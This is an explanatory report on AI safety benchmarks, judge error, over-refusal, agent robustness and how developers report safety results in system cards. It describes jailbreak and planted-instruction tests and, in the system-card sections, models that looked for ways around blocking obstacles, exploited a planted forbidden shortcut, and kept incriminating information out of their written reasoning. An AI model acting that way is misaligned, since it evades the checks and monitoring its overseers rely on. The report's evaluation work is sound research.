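Newer models vary greatly in how well they resist misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Some of the testers' methods worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the costs differed by a factor of more than 100. The average 20-point drop among open models from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to any particular model in 2026.

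AILuminate's single-message format can also make its scores misleading. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested 15 models with single-message and multi-message attacks. With multiple messages, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Nova Lite. Because the rate can rise or fall, readers cannot correct a single-message score by adding a fixed amount.

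MLCommons planned to release a full version of its jailbreak test in early 2026, but in June MLCommons still described it as a draft.

### Why unnecessary refusals count

A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would give no unsafe replies to the 1,000 original prompts or the 1,000 rewritten ones, so its violation rate would be 0% on both sets and it would have no resilience gap. AILuminate would grade it Excellent, which no real system has achieved, even though the program is useless.

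MLCommons accepts that a system could pass by refusing everything, because the test does not measure usefulness, but considers such a system an outlier. That is probably right, but milder over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones, is easier to overlook. A developer who makes a model somewhat more cautious may lower its violation rate but annoy its users, and the grade will reflect only the lower violation rate.

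Evaluators can fix this by testing harmless requests as well. Suppose they add 1,000 questions such as "How do I shoot a portrait at night?" The chatbot refuses 30 of them and the program refuses all 1,000. The chatbot now has a violation rate of 2% and an over-refusal rate of 3%, compared with 0% and 100% for the program, so the two rates together clearly distinguish them. How many wrong refusals are acceptable to prevent one unsafe reply depends on the product. A chatbot for teenagers might reasonably refuse more requests than a chatbot for locksmiths.

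HELM Safety includes XSTest to detect excessive refusal, but averaging the benchmark scores weakens its effect. If the judges count every refusal as safe, a program that refuses every request gets full marks on SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam. Even with zero on XSTest and BBQ, its mean would be 0.60, close to the lowest mean for a real model in Stanford HAI's chart, 0.63. To rule out excessive caution, a suite therefore needs to show the over-refusal rate separately or set a limit on it.

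A model can also seem safe because it did not understand the question. In a pilot test, Ghosh and colleagues paired harmless text with a picture that made the request dangerous, such as "Should I drink this?" next to a bottle of bleach. They described some open models as "safe by accident" because these models gave no unsafe advice only because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable version of such a model might understand the picture and give worse advice.

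### How judges get it wrong

People could judge the replies more accurately than software, but they could not judge 12,000 for every chatbot. An automated judge can miss an unsafe reply or wrongly flag a safe one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Goel and colleagues compared five possible judges on 921 items with known correct labels, after applying the attack techniques to the items. One judge wrongly flagged 1.3% of safe replies but missed 84.8% of unsafe ones. Another missed 11.4% of unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 75.9% of safe ones. Goel and colleagues chose a judge that missed 17.1% and wrongly flagged 29.7%, which they consider good enough for a draft but not for a finished benchmark.

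Errors of that size could change the main result. If the true violation rate is *t*, this judge will report

0.829*t* + 0.297(1 − *t*),

because it catches 82.9% of the violations and flags 29.7% of the safe replies. The average reported rate under attack was 39.9%, which gives a *t* of about 19%. The true rate may therefore have been only half of what the benchmark reported.

That estimate assumes that the judge had the same error rates on the models' replies as on the 921 items, but the baseline results show that this was not always true. Under the formula, the reported rate cannot fall below 29.7%, yet without attacks it averaged 20.1%. The judge must have flagged fewer safe replies when there was no attack, so part of the 20-point drop could come from the judge rather than the models. Goel and colleagues argue that the judge's verdicts are stable enough to grade models against a reference,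 but the size of the average drop is much less certain.

The main AILuminate test uses a different group of judges, and having several reduces the risk that one will favour models from its own developer. MLCommons can make each judge stricter or more lenient with a threshold based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is lowest when a judge assigns nearly all the probability to one verdict and highest when it splits the probability evenly. MLCommons set up the group to miss as few violations as possible, accepting many false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues name judge error as the largest source of uncertainty they observed, and the margin of error around a score can span more than one grade.

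They point out that the same judges also score the reference system, which "substantially" reduces the effect on grades, but the errors do not cancel completely. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 2% of safe replies. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 1% will get a reported rate of about 3%, and a reference system with a true rate of 2% will get about 4%. The true ratio is 0.5, which deserves a Very Good, but the reported ratio is 0.75, so the chatbot gets a Good. False alarms move every system's ratio towards 1, so systems that are safer than the reference look closer to it than they are.

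The comparison with a reference does not offset the judges' errors for the top grade, because Excellent has a fixed limit of 0.1% flagged replies. If the judges wrongly flag more than one safe reply in a thousand, even a chatbot that always replies safely will miss it. The judges' errors may therefore be part of the reason no chatbot has received an Excellent grade.

Changing the judge also makes scores harder to compare with earlier results. Goel and colleagues rescored the ordinary prompts with their new judge to compare scores before and after the attacks, so their baseline grades do not match those of the main test. OpenAI changes its graders, policies and datasets, so a model's safety score can differ between two reports even if the model is the same. For this reason, OpenAI warns that scores in its older system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones.

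### What secret prompts can and cannot prevent

Developers can train a model to respond safely to the prompts in a public test while it still does badly on others. For this reason, practitioners at an October 2024 workshop recommended holding back part of every test, according to Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice*. MLCommons keeps all 12,000 official prompts secret and has more in reserve. It drew the official and practice sets at random from the same pool, so a model that does much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones has probably learned the practice prompts.

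MLCommons also keeps its judges secret. A developer with a copy could build them into a chatbot and block every reply they would flag. The chatbot would get a perfect score but still let through any harmful reply that the judges could not recognise. The developers of AILuminate's predecessor listed ways their test could give people a false sense of safety. That list grew into *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which rates benchmarks on how well they guard against such problems.

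Because the practice and official prompts come from the same pool, a developer who trains a model on the style and topics of the practice prompts may improve its official grade without making it safer for people who express themselves differently. MLCommons discourages techniques that are likely to raise scores without a matching gain in safety, and using them may lead to exclusion from the benchmark. It can also permanently ban a system whose developer breaks its rules, but it relies partly on developers' own declarations to detect violations. Professional writers invented the prompts, so even the secret ones may not sound much like a real person in distress or a real fraudster.

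A secret prompt doesn't stay entirely secret once someone has used it. To test a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, MLCommons has to send the prompts there, and it asks developers not to record them. The jailbreak draft's 1,200 starting prompts were already public, because MLCommons took them from a public set.

Secrecy also makes the grades harder to check. After an official test, a developer receives a report with the grades but no record of individual prompts and replies. A developer whose chatbot gets a Fair for specialized advice cannot find out whether the chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicines or only left out disclaimers. Outside researchers cannot check whether the judges were right.

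## How are robustness and reliability tested?

To test robustness, an evaluator runs a model on a set of tasks, changes something that should not matter, and runs it again. Reliability tests repeat the same run without changes and check whether the results agree. Both kinds of test can reuse tasks from an ordinary capability benchmark, so they mainly require extra computing time.

### Reworded and corrupted inputs

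Rabanser and colleagues, whose study of AI agents covers 15 models, had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. They score robustness to wording as

*R* = min(accuracy on the paraphrases ÷ accuracy on the originals, 1).

An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.75. The models differed substantially on this measure, and the newest were generally only a little better than their predecessors.

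The formula compares two averages, so it can miss changes in the results of individual tasks. If an agent solves half of the tasks only in their original wording and the other half only when paraphrased, it scores a perfect 1, even though the rewording changed the result of every task. Comparing the results task by task would show these changes.

Another way to alter a question is to add irrelevant information. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes Math500-Noop, a version of a mathematics benchmark that adds to each problem one or two numerical conditions that don't affect the answer. A model that matches problems to familiar patterns may try to use the extra numbers. The test measures the relative fall in accuracy, so a drop from 90% to 72% counts as 20%, equivalent to an *R* of 0.8.

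Some tests alter inputs by adding hostile instructions. The agent benchmark AgentDojo plants them in the emails and other data that an agent reads while it works. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) report in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that GPT-4o completed 69% of AgentDojo's tasks without these attacks and 50% with them, a ratio of 0.72.

Li and colleagues also ran newer models on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another test of planted instructions. They report that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the planted instructions in essentially all of the AgentDojo attacks but in none of the 50 InjecAgent attacks. They consider the AgentDojo result a real weakness because models rank similarly across most of its simulated workplaces. But a scoring error would also affect every workplace in the same way, so someone should check the scoring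 before relying on either figure.

### Data unlike the training data

A model may work well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and badly at another. Researchers call such a change in the data a distribution shift. They test how well models handle it by training them on some sources and measuring their accuracy on a different one. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes two widely used collections of these tests: DomainBed, with seven image datasets, and WILDS, with ten real-world datasets that include satellite images and tissue slides.

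On many of these datasets, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on unfamiliar data. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line". Formally, there is a number *a* such that, for every model *f* in a collection,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(*f*)) − *a*·Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(*f*))| ≤ ε.

Here acc_ID is accuracy on familiar (in-distribution) data and acc_OOD is accuracy on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) data. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If *a* is positive and ε is small, the models' results lie close to a rising straight line. Researchers have often taken this as evidence that models rarely depend on spurious cues, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

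Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this gets the evidence backwards. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates their argument with a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the training images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue.

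Suppose that 90% of the collapsed lungs in the training data appear in X-rays that also show a chest tube, inserted as treatment. Model A relies on the tube and detects 90% of cases, while model B relies on the lung's appearance and detects 80%. The evaluator then tests both at a second hospital, which has a worse scanner but also takes X-rays after treatment. A still leads, with 85% to B's 75%, so accuracy is "on the line" and the test doesn't reveal that A depends on tubes. In an emergency department that takes X-rays before treatment, A would miss nearly every case and B would still detect about 75%.

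*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) would call the worse scanner a domain shift, which makes almost any model less accurate. A shortcut like the tube causes a selective failure, which affects only the models that use it. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test can reveal such shortcuts if the link between the cue and the right answer is reversed or much weaker in the new data. Salaudeen and colleagues show that accuracy on the line disappears when a test can expose spurious cues. They find that most leading datasets still display it and are therefore probably poor tests of this kind of robustness. They suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

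*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) offers evidence that harmful shortcuts may not be rare even in datasets that show accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four sources and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched the unfamiliar images for a subset where the relationship was reversed, and found one of 55,000 images (77%) with a correlation of −0.60. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the area around the heart.

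In a set of wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 in a subset of about 1,000 images. The subset included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the remaining photos resembled the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

The researchers used different models to select the images and to check the result, because an algorithm choosing from 71,433 images might find almost any pattern. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, so the selected images were not simply the hardest. The size of the problem also varied between datasets. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they found a clearly negative correlation in only 250 of 3,929 images.

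A negative correlation suggests a shortcut but does not show which one, and other causes can contribute. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, traced a similar reversal to noisy data combined with irrelevant features, and found that larger datasets did not eliminate it.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a more direct test for text classifiers. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a classifier relies on the word "masterpiece" to sort film reviews into positive and negative. She collects negative reviews that contain the word ("no masterpiece") and counts how often the classifier calls them positive. If it mislabels 40% of these reviews but only 10% of negative reviews without the word, it probably relies on the word. The method tests whether the difference is statistically significant, and only cues that pass go on to a second stage with artificially altered texts.

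Shortcuts also affect language data. Salaudeen and colleagues found a negative correlation in about half of a test set of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not. Developers of general-purpose models rarely publish their training data, so an outside evaluator often cannot tell whether a test differs from it.

### Repeated runs of the same task

An agent that completes a task once may fail the next time. The measure pass^k, the general form of AA-AnalystAgent's pass^5 rule, is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If attempts are independent and the agent succeeds at task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, then

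pass^k = (1/*T*) Σ *p*ᵢ^*k*,

where *T* is the number of tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that *at least one* of *k* attempts succeeds. The table compares three invented agents that all succeed on 90% of attempts.

| Agent's success rates | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | almost 100% | 58% |
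| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Pass^8 is the probability that a system succeeds in all eight independent attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. If the system has a 90% chance of success on every task, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and has an 80% chance on the other half, its average success rate is still 90%, but pass^8 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or about 58%. With a 90% average, pass^8 can range from about 43% to 90%.

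A programmer who can test eight versions of some code and keep one that works should care about pass@8, and would prefer either of the first two agents. An airline that uses an agent to process refunds cannot let a customer try eight times, and would be better off with the third. If that agent always fails on group bookings, for example, the airline can send those to its staff. The first agent could fail on any booking, so someone would have to check them all. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Rabanser and colleagues, likewise argues that targeted mitigation is possible when failures are fixed but not when they are random.

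A single run cannot distinguish these agents, since each would complete about 90 tasks out of 100. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. They measure outcome consistency by averaging (2*p̂* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p̂* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 when all its runs agree and close to 0 when about half of them succeed. With only five runs, the measure somewhat overstates consistency, because an agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

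One study tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. It set the models' temperature to zero where possible, which removes deliberate randomness from their choice of words. Outcome consistency across repeated runs was still low for all 15. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

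### Broken tools and long tasks

Agents depend on other software, which sometimes fails. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20%, including failed logins and errors from the agent's tools. Separately, they changed the names and data formats in those tools. In both cases they divided accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy, as they had for paraphrases.

Most models scored close to the maximum on both tests, so they coped better with broken software than with a reworded request. This is surprising, but the tests covered only some of the faults that can occur. An error message shows that something has failed, whereas a plausible but wrong account balance does not.

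Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). On GAIA's harder tasks, most models were less predictable in how much time and money they used, and slightly worse at judging whether they had succeeded. Their robustness to faults and rewording did not vary consistently with difficulty.

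Safe behaviour can also change as a task gets longer. Li and colleagues cite Hadeliya and colleagues (2026), who found that refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% when the text a model had to process exceeded 100,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). Many agents summarise their earlier work when they run out of room for more text, and the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues describe real incidents in which such omissions led agents to take destructive actions, but they found no benchmark that tests for this problem.

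### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

The Princeton framework has twelve measures: four of consistency, three of robustness, three of predictability and two of safety. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups.

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that developers may need to give reliability separate attention. They used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and acknowledge that other setups could give different results.

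Greater capability ensures reliability only when an agent's average success rate is close to 100%. An agent that averages 99% must have a pass^8 of at least 92%, but one that averages 90% can be far less dependable, as the table shows. Many useful agents average 90% or less.

The framework's measures also depend more on accuracy than the researchers claim. The researchers score predictability as 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always states its average success rate as its confidence cannot tell which tasks it will get wrong, yet it scores 0.75 with a 50% success rate and 0.91 with a 90% rate. Better accuracy alone can therefore raise part of the reliability score, which makes the small overall improvement more striking.

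Errors in a benchmark can distort these scores too. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. An agent that correctly solves a task whose answer key is wrong looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent.

In March 2026, the researchers submitted their comment on NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarking. They asked NIST to make reliability a standard objective and to require repeated runs. The draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also asked NIST to recommend testing with altered inputs and reporting the worst failures as well as the average. Their evidence came from an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models released up to late 2025.

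The later version, which includes models released up to mid-2026, supports most of the comment but weakens its warning that most agents could not predict which tasks they would fail. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate noticeably better. It had also generally become better at separating individual successes from failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. An airline might therefore now have some use for an agent's confidence estimates, but someone who wants help with open-ended research should still be wary of them.

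### Do agent-safety benchmarks ignore robustness?

Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks of agent safety published between April 2023 and March 2026 and sorted them into ten categories of risk. None focused primarily on robustness and reliability, though seven covered them partially. The researchers call this a "complete evaluation blind spot".

The finding depends on how they define robustness. Their category covers invented facts that lead to wrong actions, errors that spread through a plan, and behaviour that changes when the input changes slightly. They put resistance to planted instructions and to attacks on an agent's memory in two other categories, which have five and seven primary benchmarks. One benchmark appears in both, so at least 11 of the 40 are mainly about robustness if the term includes resistance to attack, as it does for many researchers. They themselves describe BAD-ACTS,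 one of the seven partial cases, as a benchmark of robustness to harm caused by hostile agents.

Li and colleagues included only benchmarks that explicitly measure safety, security or alignment, so a test of how consistently agents complete ordinary tasks would not qualify. One author first classified the benchmarks, and three language models then checked the classifications for mistakes. The models accepted 99.1% of the entries, but the researchers warn that this figure probably overstates the reliability of the classifications.

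They recommend that future robustness benchmarks use at least five paraphrases of each test case and report how results vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues had already used five paraphrases and five runs in a February 2026 preprint, which is not among the 40. The preprint applies new measures to existing benchmarks, so leaving it out is defensible, but it shows that researchers had begun to test the reliability of agents.

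The Princeton robustness scores compare how often agents complete their tasks, not how often they break rules. An agent might check a customer's identity when asked to "cancel my subscription" but skip the check when asked to "end my plan", and still complete both tasks. To detect this, an evaluator would have to compare how often the agent breaks rules under each wording.

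## How much less do developers report on safety than on capability?

A buyer who cannot run safety tests has to rely on what developers publish. Two tables in Stanford HAI's 2026 index mark which benchmark results the developers of seven prominent models reported. One table covers nine capability benchmarks and the other covers nine responsible-AI benchmarks. By a count of the marks, developers reported about 36 of 63 possible results for capability (57%) and 5 of 63 for responsible AI (8%).

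| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Stanford HAI writes that almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 account for 30 of the 36 entries in its capability table. Grok 4.1 has no entries in either the capability or the responsible-AI table. The gap between capability and responsible-AI reporting is widest for the four models whose developers report the most, which together have 83% of their capability cells filled and 11% of their responsible-AI cells.

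### Are the two lists comparable?

The capability list includes MMLU, GPQA, the AIME mathematics competition and SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Stanford HAI describes these as the shared standard for reporting capability, so a high count partly reflects the choice of benchmarks. Some rows are also easy to satisfy. For example, a developer gets a tick for MMLU by reporting any one of three versions.

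The responsible-AI list is more mixed. BBQ, HarmBench and StrongREJECT test behaviour, SimpleQA tests factual accuracy, and Cybench and WMDP test dangerous skills or knowledge. In MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, one model tries to manipulate another. Both come from OpenAI's own collection of tests, and other developers had no particular reason to adopt them. The ninth row, Toxic WildChat, is based on toxic conversations.

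A table of nine little-used capability benchmarks could also be almost empty. But the mix of benchmarks cannot explain the whole difference. Without SimpleQA, Cybench and WMDP, the table has 42 cells, and the five ticks could fill at most 12% of them.

The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study AI evaluation, treats a missing score in its own database as "a claim not made" and never estimates the score. By that standard, Gemini 3's empty column means only that Google published no result on these nine tests. Google may have run some of them privately, or run better tests.

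Stanford HAI gives much the same caveat about its own table. It says the gaps do not necessarily mean that developers ignore responsible AI, because they carry out internal evaluations, red-teaming (open-ended searching for failures) and alignment testing, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends. It adds, however, that they rarely disclose this work through a common set of benchmarks. A few shared capability tests let outsiders compare models, verify results and follow progress over time, but no equivalent has become common practice for safety. Stanford HAI also pointed out this gap in its 2024 and 2025 reports.

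### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

Readers can check this reply against recent system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, covers topics from harmful requests to hallucinations and alignment. The table below counts the tests in sections 4 to 8.6. Each separately described set of prompts or tasks counts as one test, however many categories it has. The count excludes the card's tests of dangerous capabilities and of how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning.

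| Area | Tests reported | Public benchmarks | Tests an outsider could repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and unnecessary refusals | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks and planted instructions | 5 | 0 | 0 without the attack sets |
| Health and mental health | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Factual errors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment | 8 | 0 | 0, though one adapts an academic benchmark |
| **Total** | **23** | **2** | **2** |

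Another reader might split or merge a few of these tests, but the proportions would hardly change. OpenAI reports a lot of safety testing, but almost none of it uses public benchmarks. None of Stanford HAI's nine responsible-AI tests appears in these sections, so Astra would have received no ticks for the 23 tests.

The two public benchmarks are HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, which grade answers to medical questions. They show what an outsider gains from a public test. OpenAI publishes its correction for long answers: on HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's raw score was 68.2 with an average of 3,185 characters, so its adjusted score should be

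68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000)/500 ≈ 64.7,

which is the score OpenAI reports. Anyone with access to the model could also rerun the questions. That matters because OpenAI had to revise Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22 after misconfiguring the original evaluation. An outsider could have caught that mistake, but has no way of catching a similar one in the 21 other tests.

Two of those 21 come close to being repeatable. For one, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 attacks from its own arena on Astra, and anyone with the same selection could repeat the test. For the other, OpenAI adapted ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, by planting a forbidden shortcut to see whether a model stuck on a very hard problem would take it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. An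 outsider could get ExploitGym but not OpenAI's modified version.

Even with every prompt, an outsider would often be testing a different system from the one OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran many of these tests on the model without the released product's safeguards, which is a sensible way to find out how the model itself behaves, but customers cannot switch those safeguards off.

### Can private tests show improvement?

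OpenAI built several of its tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly. This keeps the tests difficult but makes comparisons between old and new models hard to interpret. OpenAI also warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use.

Suppose an old model and a new one each give an unsafe answer to 5% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the old model failed, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 95%. The new model will look far safer even though the two are equally safe.

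Astra's lead on such tests may therefore be partly an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges this for its fixed set of jailbreaks, saying that older models should be expected to do worse because the attacks were designed to beat them. It generated half of the attacks with a program it had not used in training, which guards against Astra having learned them but does not make the comparison with older models fair.

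Other results in the card are less open to this objection, and most readers would learn more from them than from a BBQ score. One test, which OpenAI wrote after it had finished training Astra, places the model in a workplace where an obstacle, such as an access error, has just blocked it. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the obstacle in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI published this unflattering 19% rate and also reported that Astra is better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor.

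### What Anthropic reported about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, covers weapons, hacking, automated AI research, child safety, mental health, elections, political bias and agent behaviour. It includes several unfavourable results. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single messages than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did worse on requests about tracking people and about influence operations. When Anthropic tested models as agents without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

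Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), gives a more favourable impression. Its safety section opens with the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated situations. It does say that the alignment testing has limits, and it links to the card. But a buyer who reads only the announcement will learn that the new model is the best on Anthropic's main alignment test without learning that it got worse at handling requests about surveillance.

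Anthropic uses some shared benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the most responsible-AI ticks in Stanford HAI's table, includes BBQ and a Gray Swan test for agents among many other safety tests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, BBQ is the only public benchmark with its own heading among the safeguards tests. Hacking tests are more often shared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which both measure hacking skill rather than safe behaviour. ExploitBench is also in Epoch AI's capability index, and OpenAI adapted ExploitGym for Astra.

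### Why the two companies' results cannot be set side by side

On its own tests, OpenAI found Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in its own audit, Anthropic found Opus 5.5 the best of the models it had examined. Both claims may well be true, but a buyer can't use them to choose between Astra and Opus 5.5.

Similar-sounding measures can also count different things. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compares the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic's 153-page card gives the chance that an attack succeeds within up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI's 60-page card reports resistance to jailbreak attempts. If a model resists 99% of individual attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Two companies with equally robust models could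 therefore truthfully report 99% resistance and an 87% attack success rate.

The difference appears even within Astra's card. On OpenAI's own test of instructions planted in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks. On Gray Swan's test, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used different attacks, so both figures can be correct, but a reader who sees only the first would probably expect fewer successful attacks than one who sees only the second.

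In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi wants every developer to run every test that any developer runs. This would make the results comparable, but the companies would have to give their private prompts to competitors, who could train on them. An outside body can make the same comparison while keeping the prompts secret, as MLCommons does for AILuminate. Developers would still have to agree to be tested, or the body would have to test products that anyone can buy.

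### How detailed is reporting on social harms?

A count of tests treats a vague sentence the same as a full account of an experiment. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, graded the detail instead. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, along with 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from outsiders. They then scored how each covered seven subjects, from 0 to 3:

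- 0 if there was no evaluation.
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "We check for bias".
- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, such as a score on BBQ.
- 3 for enough detail to understand how the evaluators got the result.

Modified rules for the environmental and financial categories gave credit for information about hardware and resources. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items, and the team discussed their disagreements.

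The table gives average scores for the release reports. The first column of scores is calculated from the study's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models.

| Subject | All 186 reports | Early 2024 (Q1, 18 models) | Spring 2025 (Q2, 22 models) | Summer 2025 (Q3, 11 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence | 0.91 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
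| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of the seven | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Developers gave the most detail on sensitive content, the subject closest to what benchmarks usually score as safety, but the average report scored below a vague mention. Google averaged 2.00 on sensitive content, Meta 1.75, Anthropic 1.33, OpenAI 1.29 and Mistral 0.45. Only 8% of the reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

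The averages across all seven subjects are a weaker guide to safety reporting, because they also cover environmental costs and working conditions. Anthropic averaged only 0.51, partly because it scored zero on both. A company could publish an excellent account of its jailbreak testing and still score badly overall.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, especially on bias and the environment. The decline is clear for the environment, where the average score fell from at least 2.0 in the middle two quarters of 2022 to 0.18 in the summer of 2025. Reports on bias also became less detailed until the spring of 2025, but the score then more than tripled in one quarter. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so the rise may be a blip, but it is a reason not to assume that the decline continued. Comparing successive models from the same company gives better evidence, because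 changes in the mix of companies cannot affect it. Meta reported in detail on bias for OPT, LLaMA-1 and Llama 2 but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar patterns at Google and Anthropic.

Stanford HAI reports that the average score on a separate measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, also fell in 2025, to 40, after rising from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The index covers much more than safety tests, including training data and computing resources.

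### Do outsiders really report more thoroughly?

Reuel and colleagues found an average score of 2.64 for third-party evaluations and 0.77 for first-party ones. The first-party average is higher than the 0.56 in the table, presumably because it includes evaluations that developers published after release.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in quality. A developer's report gets a zero for each subject it leaves out. An outside paper about bias cannot have received zeros for the other six subjects, because even a perfect 3 for bias would then average out at 0.43. The outsiders' average of 2.64 must therefore reflect how well they cover the subjects they chose, while the developers' average also reflects the subjects they left out. Reuel and colleagues also searched for outside papers by subject and generally accepted only peer-reviewed ones, which can be expected to explain their methods.

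Many outsiders investigate in detail the bias and harmful content that developers barely mention. But outsiders concentrate on popular models, particularly American and Chinese ones, and they cannot find out how much energy a training run used or how much a moderator earned unless the developer reveals it.

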